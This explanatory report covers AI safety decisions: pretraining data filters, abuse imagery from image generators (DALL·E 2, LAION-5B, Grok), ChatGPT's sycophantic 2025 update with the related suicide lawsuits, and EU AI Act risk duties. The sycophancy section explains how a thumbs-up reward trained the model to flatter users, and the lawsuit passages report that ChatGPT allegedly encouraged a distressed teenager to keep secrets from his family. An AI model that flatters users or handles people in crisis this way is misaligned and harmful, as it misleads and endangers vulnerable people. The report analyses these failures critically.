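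Average test scores can hide this loss. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models on harmless biology, they left out questions on virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with the dual-use test. That was reasonable, since developers can't expect a model to know a subject they removed from its training data. But it left out the fields where a filter is likely to do the most damage to harmless knowledge.

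Developers of hosted models can correct such mistakes more easily. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, which initially blocked too many legitimate requests. In August 2026, the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If the company had removed the biology knowledge from the pretraining data, it could not have restored it as easily, or given it only to researchers it had checked.

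Some researchers hope to combine the two approaches by concentrating dangerous knowledge in a small group of parameters during pretraining. A developer could then remove those parameters from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. Anthropic has experimented with one such method, called GRAM, but has not tested it on a leading model or applied it to any version of Claude. The company warns that some dual-use knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

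Biologists who need the missing knowledge can train it back into an open-weight model themselves. In the protein study this cost less than $80, so a filter would hardly delay anyone who had the data and the skills, whether a laboratory or an attacker.

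## Image generators and sexual abuse imagery

Developers who filter biology out of language models are guarding against an attack that may never happen, but the misuse of image generators was much easier to predict. If a program draws whatever people describe, some people will ask it for sexual images of children, or of real adults who have not consented. OpenAI acted on this risk before it trained its image generator DALL·E 2. The publishers of a widely used dataset acted only after researchers found abuse images in it. The company behind the chatbot Grok tightened its safeguards after users had made sexual images of strangers on a huge scale.

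AI-generated images of child sexual abuse do harm even though they are not photographs. According to the British government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), they often show real children, including existing victims of abuse, and offenders use them for grooming and blackmail. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove this material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

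### OpenAI's filter and its side effect

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company's engineers removed sexual and graphically violent images before training. They defined each category, collected a few hundred pictures that fitted it and a few hundred that did not, and trained a classifier on them. People then labelled more pictures of the kinds the classifier got wrong.

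The engineers set the classifier to remove anything doubtful. They lost about 5 per cent of the data this way, most of it harmless. They reasoned that they could always train a model on more data later, but would find it much harder to remove what it had already learned.

To check the filter, they trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit material when asked for it. Unexpectedly, it also drew almost no women when asked for "a ceo". The unfiltered version also drew more men than women, but by a smaller margin.

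OpenAI suspected that pictures of women on the internet may be sexualised more often than pictures of men, and that the classifier may also have been biased. Either would make the filter remove more pictures of women than of men. The captions supported this, because filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14 per cent and "man" by only 6 per cent.

The engineers corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more influence in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Only a third of the remaining pictures then show dogs. Counting each dog picture twice restores the balance.

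With hundreds of millions of pictures, nobody could list every affected group by hand. OpenAI therefore trained a second classifier to guess whether a picture came from the original dataset or the filtered one, and gave each picture the weight

P(original | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives an 80 per cent chance that a picture came from the original dataset, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The engineers deliberately kept the classifier fairly crude because they wanted it to detect broad categories, and a very accurate one might have learned the filter's own rules instead.

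With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1 per cent of their original values. Captions are only a rough guide to what a model will draw, however, and the method only restores the original balance, so a model that drew mostly male executives before filtering would still do so.

OpenAI later used less strict filters for its next generator, DALL·E 3. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this gave the model more training data and reduced its bias against drawing women. OpenAI also relied on safeguards around the model, such as having ChatGPT refuse certain requests, which it could do because it hosts the model.

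### LAION-5B: a small clean-up that came too late

LAION, a German nonprofit, took far less care with LAION-5B, its public list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures. Stability AI, which helped fund the list, used it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator.

There had been warnings about LAION's data. Fortune (2023) reported that Google had trained its image generator, Imagen, on a LAION dataset, then decided in 2022 not to release the generator after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the data. According to 404 Media, LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats the possibility that the data contained abuse images.

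In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, confirmed the problem in Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. The researchers used hashing, which turns a picture into a short code that a computer can compare with the codes of known abuse images. They found at least 1,008 abuse images and thousands of suspected ones, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. They had examined only part of the LAION-5B dataset, so the true number was probably higher, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023).

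LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. That was fewer than one link in two million, whereas OpenAI had removed one picture in twenty. LAION could have asked the same organisations for help before it first published the dataset. Hashing recognises only images that someone has already catalogued, so an early check would have missed new ones, but it would have caught many of the images that Stanford found.

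The clean-up could not remove images from copies of the dataset that people had already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to avoid them. The Observatory asked people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or get help cleaning them, but could not make them do so. No one could recall downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion either. Gupta (2024) noted in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* that by January 2024, simple tools let anyone with a laptop run and adapt such models.

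Even a perfect early clean-up of the training data might have changed the models' abilities only slightly. Thorn, an American nonprofit that develops technology to protect children, warns that a model able to draw both children and nude adults can combine the two. Removing known abuse images protects the children in them by limiting the images' further circulation, but to remove this ability, a developer would also have to remove either adult sexual images, as OpenAI tried to do, or images of children.

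Filtering the training data may not be enough either. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports preliminary results from Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. Her team automatically removed about 94 per cent of the training images for a concept such as children, but the model could still draw a child wearing glasses. The experiment used harmless pictures, but it suggests that a model can learn a common subject from the few examples a filter misses. Dangerous biology is rarer in training data, which may make it easier to filter out.

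### Voluntary principles and the legal risk of testing

In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit concerned with responsible technology, announced a set of "Safety by Design" principles that several developers had agreed to follow. The developers included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and Civitai, a website for sharing image models. They promised to keep abuse images out of their training data, test whether their models could make them, assess models before release and keep looking for misuse afterwards. xAI, which makes Grok, was not among the companies that agreed.

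It is hard to tell how much the promises achieved. Mithani found in September 2025 that few companies talked publicly about testing for abuse images. Anthropic said that its own experts did such tests, but did not explain how.

Companies may be keeping quiet because the testing is legally risky. A tester who gets a model to produce an abuse image may have committed a crime. US federal law has no exemption for this work, and Arkansas's state exemption does not protect testers from federal prosecution. Even Thorn avoids some tests because its staff cannot tell which are legal. To learn how their detection software performs on real abuse material, its engineers have to wait for feedback from organisations permitted to hold that material.

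Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to protect good-faith testers. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute them, as it did for security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Because offenders might pose as testers, Pfefferkorn would protect only a company's employees and contractors. A narrower US Senate proposal, described in Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, would shield developers from civil claims if they follow an official framework for finding abuse images in their training data.

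Britain has gone further. In November 2025, a Home Office minister's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) proposed a defence for people who test whether AI models can produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. The defence became law in the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The Act gives a minister the power to permit suitable organisations to test, and testers have no protection until the minister uses that power.

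### Grok's image editor

The hazard was thoroughly documented by late 2025. In December, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave all Grok users tools for generating and editing images. Grok was also available inside X, Musk's social network. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a stranger could therefore take an ordinary photo from someone's post, have Grok turn it into a sexual image, and share the result on the same network.

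Users made millions of such images, mainly of women and girls, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The research group AI Forensics examined posts from 25 December to 1 January and reported that 53 per cent of Grok's images of people showed them in minimal clothing, and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the number of sexualised images of children at about 23,000.

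The company first restricted the image tools on X to paying users. By 15 January, X said it had also stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Neither step solved the problem. Virginia's attorney general, who later sued, alleges that the paywall only made the abuse profitable and that people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recounts Reuters' finding that Grok would produce sexualised images even when users told it that the person had not consented. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and people were openly sharing guides to getting round the restrictions, according to Clubic's summary of the investigation, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels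 non consentis* (2026).

The EU's Digital Services Act required X to look for such hazards. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reviews the three annual risk reports X had produced under the law. X did not assess Grok in any of them, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025.

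xAI may have knowingly accepted the risk rather than overlooked it. The company had advertised Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems refuse. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that it instructed Grok in writing to "assume good intent". If the allegations are true, a better hazard analysis would have made little difference, because the company already knew about the hazard.

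The company, now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence, rejects this account. In a statement quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), it blamed "bad actors" and said it had promptly tightened its protections. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

### Investigations, lawsuits and new bans

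Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January and was still gathering evidence nine months later. Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content in its October update, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), but had not yet issued provisional findings. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission's case was also unresolved in early December.

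On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the companies formerly called xAI under consumer protection laws, accusing them of misleading the public about Grok's safeguards. Penalties can reach $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total would depend on what the courts count as a violation. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued separately, alleging that abusers used school photographs to make illegal images of one of them.

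The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 outlawed deepfake pornography made without consent. Britain's 2026 Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess or supply a model adapted to produce child abuse images. The British government says this offence targets offenders who adapt models, not the developers of general-purpose ones.

A new EU ban applies to developers. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers must build in adequate safeguards before they put a system on the market, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. NewsIreland.EU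 (2026), in *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began.

### How much did timing matter?

The late repair to Grok does not seem to have been difficult engineering. X announced its main restriction within ten days of Ofcom first contacting it, although that restriction worked poorly. The main consequences of waiting were the harm and the lawsuits. Clubic reports that before selling shares to the public, SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million. That figure covers what the company might have to pay and does not measure the harm suffered by the people in the pictures. OpenAI has not published what its filter cost, but the known drawbacks were some lost data and a bias that its engineers mostly corrected.

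A company that counts only its own costs may still prefer to wait, like the pharmacy in the earlier example. Harrison Dupré notes that Musk praised a rise in X's user numbers while the images were spreading.

A filter like OpenAI's would have solved only part of Grok's problem, because many of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and a model can learn to draw swimwear without seeing any pornography. xAI could have prevented the harm more dependably by not letting people edit photographs of strangers, or by keeping the editor out of a social network where the results could spread at once.

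The law on testing also does not explain why the company failed to act. Testers could have lawfully discovered much of the problem by using photographs of consenting adult colleagues, without trying to make an image of a child.

LAION's case most clearly supports acting early, because removing a few thousand links before publication would have kept those images out of every copy. The contrast between OpenAI and xAI is harder to interpret because DALL·E 2 came out more than three years earlier and mainly drew new pictures from text, while Grok edited photographs inside a social network. The companies also had different attitudes toward sexual content, which probably affected every safeguard they chose.

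Grok's images were also unusually easy to count because users posted them publicly. Outsiders cannot see what people make privately with a hosted generator, so the lack of a similar scandal over DALL·E 2 is weak evidence that its filter worked. OpenAI's test of the two GLIDE models is better evidence because the models differed only in their training data, but the company did not publish how much less explicit material the filtered model produced.

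## ChatGPT's flattering update and users in distress

OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's training data before it built the model, but it missed a fault in ChatGPT that researchers had described years earlier. In April 2025 it released an update that made the chatbot flatter people and encourage their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but it has found it much harder to protect users who confide in ChatGPT about suicide or delusions.

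*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model gains approval by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate its answers, without improving the answers. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, found this tendency in five leading chatbots and showed that people sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one. By 2025 OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy.

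### A new reward for pleasing the user

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each such update involves new post-training. The model writes answers to sample questions, and a set of *reward signals* scores them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

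In April OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used newer data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user plans to put all his savings into a friend's restaurant. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs signal counts for 20 per cent of the total, the candid answer scores higher overall, 7.2 to 6.6. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4. OpenAI has not published the real weights, but the example shows how a useful extra signal can make training favour flattery.

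OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People press thumbs-up soon after reading an answer, before they know whether the advice was good.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before release, OpenAI used automated tests to measure skills such as mathematics and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety tests, which focused on harm by malicious users but included questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model to judge how it behaved, and a small number of ordinary users tried it.

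The new model generally did well on automated tests of behaviour, and users in the trial seemed to like it. But the trial used measures such as thumbs-up rates and users' preferences between answers, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up. A model could therefore do well in the trial because it was more flattering. Testing the triage assistant against nurses' old decisions would have had the same weakness.

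No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not include this work. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy and were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

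### Why the rollback was quick

The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was behaving badly. The company said it validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

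OpenAI could act this quickly because it hosted GPT-4o and still had the older version, so it could send every conversation to that version without retraining.

The programmer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage. As in Google's quota outage, the failure came from parts that had seemed sound separately. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, improve its user trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and to consider blocking a release over behavioural problems, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. OpenAI did cancel a release in 2026. However, it did not say in either account of the April update how much more sycophantic the model had become, so outsiders cannot judge how large a problem its tests missed.

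The rollback could not undo what people had already done on the chatbot's advice. It also restored a version of GPT-4o that may itself have been too agreeable. The best-known case of alleged harm ended two weeks before the update.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the later lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. It blames the design of GPT-4o, including its sycophancy, memory for personal details and imitation of human empathy.

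The complaint also says OpenAI gradually loosened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm. It says that in 2022 ChatGPT refused outright to discuss the subject, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told the model to give users who raised it "a space" to feel heard and not to leave the conversation. It alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The complaint says Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

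Tech Policy Press summarises another allegation, that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence. If this is true, OpenAI had built a way to detect the danger but had not made it stop the conversation or alert anyone who could help, the same gap as in Google's quota system.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing, the company said the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. A chatbot could urge someone to seek help a hundred times and still give harmful answers at other times, so neither side's count shows what caused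 his death.

Other families and users sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that it had knowingly released a sycophantic and manipulative product, according to *OpenAI Hit With Wave Of Suits Over 'Suicide Coach' ChatGPT* (Atkins, 2025). A California court has since consolidated many of the cases. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes a motion that describes eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In August 2026 the judge chose the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026).

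A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026, a judge refused to pause the federal case while a related state case continues, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed their own on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged.

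In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that brings cases against technology companies, announced a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. The group says he had no history of mental health problems. This could matter because OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies partly on Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts.

No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of these harms. The rulings so far are about where and how the cases will proceed, so the claims about OpenAI's design choices and motives remain allegations.

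### How many users are in distress?

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that the same share showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, severe conditions in which people may lose touch with reality or become dangerously overexcited. Some people fall into more than one group.

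These small percentages represent many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 and more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). With that many users, 0.15 per cent is 750,000 to 1.35 million people a week.

The estimates are uncertain because software makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose it checks a million users, 700 of whom show signs of psychosis or mania. If it finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, it will flag about 1,630 people, more than twice the true number. OpenAI warns that its figures may change considerably as its methods improve. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any group of this size includes many people in crisis.

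OpenAI had announced new safeguards in September 2025, a few days after the Raine suit. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company had begun sending some conversations that showed acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which it said followed safety rules more consistently. OpenAI introduced parental controls the same month. More than 170 clinicians then helped it improve GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, by writing ideal answers, rating responses and giving advice.

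The table shows OpenAI's reported results for the October version of GPT-5. An undesired answer is one that falls short of the company's own guidelines.

| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in undesired answers in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
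| Good answers in automated tests, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Good answers in automated tests, October version of GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

Every measure improved, including the clinicians' ratings of more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. But the clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, and OpenAI wrote the guidelines and ran the automated tests. The main limitation is that these figures measure what the chatbot wrote, and OpenAI has not shown how many people sought help or avoided harm because of the changes.

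### Alerts for parents

Some of the later safeguards rely on another person. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert if the child seems to be in danger. Since May 2026, adults have also been able to choose a friend or relative whom OpenAI may notify after its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI has also introduced age prediction, which uses an account's activity to estimate whether the user is under 18 and, if so, applies stricter settings. This could protect teenagers who give a false age, but a teenager mistaken for an adult would still get the adult version.

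In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with further protections. In *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026), child-safety experts said the company first had to prove it could be trusted. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) then reported the results of more than 4,000 prompts, some from before the launch and some from after. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families.

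Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay, but the parent alerts mostly did not. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked for 15 minutes about harming herself. Other conversations lasted up to an hour. In one part of the assessment, the system sent two alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

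OpenAI disputes the findings and has defended how it links accounts. The testers' invented conversations may also differ from those of real teenagers, and the institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. But the result is worrying because a parent who expects alerts may assume that no alert means all is well.

### Could OpenAI have known?

OpenAI had nearly everything it needed to identify sycophancy before the April update. Researchers had measured it, the company's own rules discouraged it, and its staff had discussed it. A simple test is to ask the model to judge the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and see whether the verdict changes. Running a few thousand such questions on the old and new versions would take far less computing than training a model. OpenAI was already adding sycophancy tests a week after the update reached everyone,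 which suggests that technical difficulty had not kept it from adding them earlier.

The case for this test depends on the harm a sycophantic model could do to hundreds of millions of users before anyone withdrew it. The rollback took about a day, so avoiding that work would hardly have justified even this test.

The test might still have missed the problem, because a model that judges business plans fairly may encourage an angry person to act rashly. The testers' unease was a broader but vague warning, and a company that blocked every update its testers disliked would sometimes withhold a real improvement.

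In its defence, OpenAI says that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus of its safety work. It also argues that real use helps reveal subtle problems that tests miss. Its later estimates partly support that argument, since they imply that a week's trial with 10,000 typical users would include only about seven who showed signs of psychosis or mania, too few to tell whether a new version treated them worse.

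A company can test rare situations without hundreds of millions of users by writing difficult conversations in advance and asking clinicians to judge the answers, as OpenAI did later in 2025. OpenAI's release tests already included questions about suicide before the April update, so it knew that people in crisis might turn to ChatGPT. It could not have known from the design how many would. It may also have been hard to predict how months of conversation would affect a lonely person, and tests of single answers would not reveal this. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

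The missing sycophancy test was therefore an avoidable failure, but OpenAI could learn the scale of distress among users only after release. A slower release could have limited the damage from both, in line with Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct. OpenAI went from a small trial to all its users in two days. If it had stopped at 1 per cent for a week, the update would have reached about 5 million people instead of 500 million. By OpenAI's later estimates, about 3,500 of those 5 million would have shown signs of psychosis or mania, enough for a careful study. But OpenAI would have had to examine the model's answers to those people, because the thumbs-up rate might still have been high.

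## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to assess risks before sale

OpenAI decided for itself which tests its flattering update had to pass, but the European Union's AI Act takes part of that decision away from developers. Before the first sale of a system that the Act classes as high-risk, the *provider* (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must look for hazards, control its data and prepare for human oversight. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

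### Which systems are high-risk

*Article 6* of the Act (European Commission online edition) sets out the rules for classifying AI systems as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The list also covers emergency triage, so the hospital assistant in the earlier example would be high-risk. General chatbots are not on the list, and self-driving cars come mainly under separate vehicle laws.

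Suppose a company plans a recruitment tool that reads job applications, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows the employer the top 20. Based on examples in the European Commission's *Employment* guide, this tool is almost certainly high-risk, because recruiters would rely on the ranking even if they could overrule it. Having a person make the final decision does not by itself change the classification, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI Classification*.

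The Act exempts narrow tasks, such as scheduling interviews or confirming that a lawyer belongs to the bar. A tool that helps applicants tailor their own CVs is outside the recruitment category. The company's choice of purpose therefore determines its legal duties before it collects any data.

### Article 9: risk management

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. It has to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. The provider must also evaluate risks from foreseeable misuse, take account of what it learns after release, and adopt suitable measures.

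The recruitment company plans to train its tool on 40,000 old applications to predict which applicants recruiters would invite to interview. Its analysts notice that recruiters often rejected people with gaps in their careers. The tool could learn to do the same and turn away qualified parents and people who have been ill. The analysts also foresee that some applicants will hide keywords in their CVs to raise their scores.

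Article 9 then sets an order of preference. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must add controls, where appropriate, for risks that it cannot eliminate. It must also give information to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, and train the deployer's staff where appropriate. This order is close to the three-step hierarchy of controls in ISO/IEC Guide 51.

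For the recruitment tool, the company could change the design so that the tool scores applicants on the skills the job requires and cannot see employment dates. As a control, the tool could send any CV with hidden text to a recruiter without a score. In its information for employers, the company might state that it has tested the tool only on French applications for office jobs. If the design change is feasible, the company cannot simply keep the original model and warn employers that it may treat parents unfairly.

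The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 gives no numerical limit, so the provider has to make the first judgment. The Commission's stricter 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticised that wording as unworkable because it left no room to consider cost. The final version limits the duty to what is technically feasible, but providers and regulators can still disagree about whether it requires an expensive redesign that would remove only a small risk.

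The wording on misuse is also awkward. Providers must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but the step requiring them to adopt measures refers only to risks from intended use. The order of preference, however, covers every risk the provider has evaluated. A cautious company would address both kinds of risk. Model cards seldom mention malicious use, so a clearer rule would have been useful.

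Before sale, the provider must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The recruitment company might set a limit of two percentage points on the difference between shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women. Setting the limit before testing makes a bad result harder to excuse. But a test covers only the hazards somebody thought to measure, as with OpenAI's flattering update.

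### Article 10: data governance

Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train and test a high-risk system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, so French applications alone would be poor training data for a tool sold in Poland.

The provider has to examine where the data came from, how people labelled it and what it is supposed to measure. The recruitment company would have to write down its assumption that an interview invitation means the applicant was suitable. Once written down, the assumption looks doubtful, for the same reason that nurses' old decisions were poor labels for the triage assistant. The company could instead ask several experienced recruiters to assess old applications against a list of required skills, without seeing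 names or dates.

The company must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. Suppose a trial version shortlists 30 per cent of qualified men and 21 per cent of qualified women. Deleting the applicants' sex from the data might change little, because career gaps can reveal much the same information. The company would have to find the cause, correct the data or the design, and repeat the test.

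Article 10 emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. If employers hire mostly people the tool ranks highly, and the company then trains the tool on those hires, the tool will learn from its own earlier rankings. Dobbe's predictive policing example has the same feedback loop.

Testing for some kinds of discrimination requires sensitive data. The company cannot easily tell whether its tool disadvantages disabled applicants without knowing who they are, but EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of health data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, permits such use in exceptional cases. The company must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the permitted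 storage period ends.

Article 10's data controls are mostly about whether data gives a fair and accurate picture of the people a system will affect. A dataset could meet that standard and still contain dangerous knowledge, such as the biology that developers use filters to keep out of language models.

### Article 14: human oversight

Under *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, notice malfunctions, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. The provider can build features for this into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

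The recruitment tool could have an override button and still fail this standard. If 400 people apply for a job and the screen shows only the top 20, the recruiter has no reason to reconsider the other 380. A better design would mix in 20 randomly chosen applications from the lower-ranked group and hide the scores until the recruiter had assessed all 40. If she would interview three of the 20 randomly chosen applicants, the tool may have missed about 57 suitable people among the 380. One sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but the employer can combine samples from many vacancies.

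Article 14 also requires the provider to help people stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this rule and the Act's unequal division of responsibility for the problem between providers and deployers. The division matters because the recruitment company designs the screen, but the employer decides how many applications each recruiter must handle per hour.

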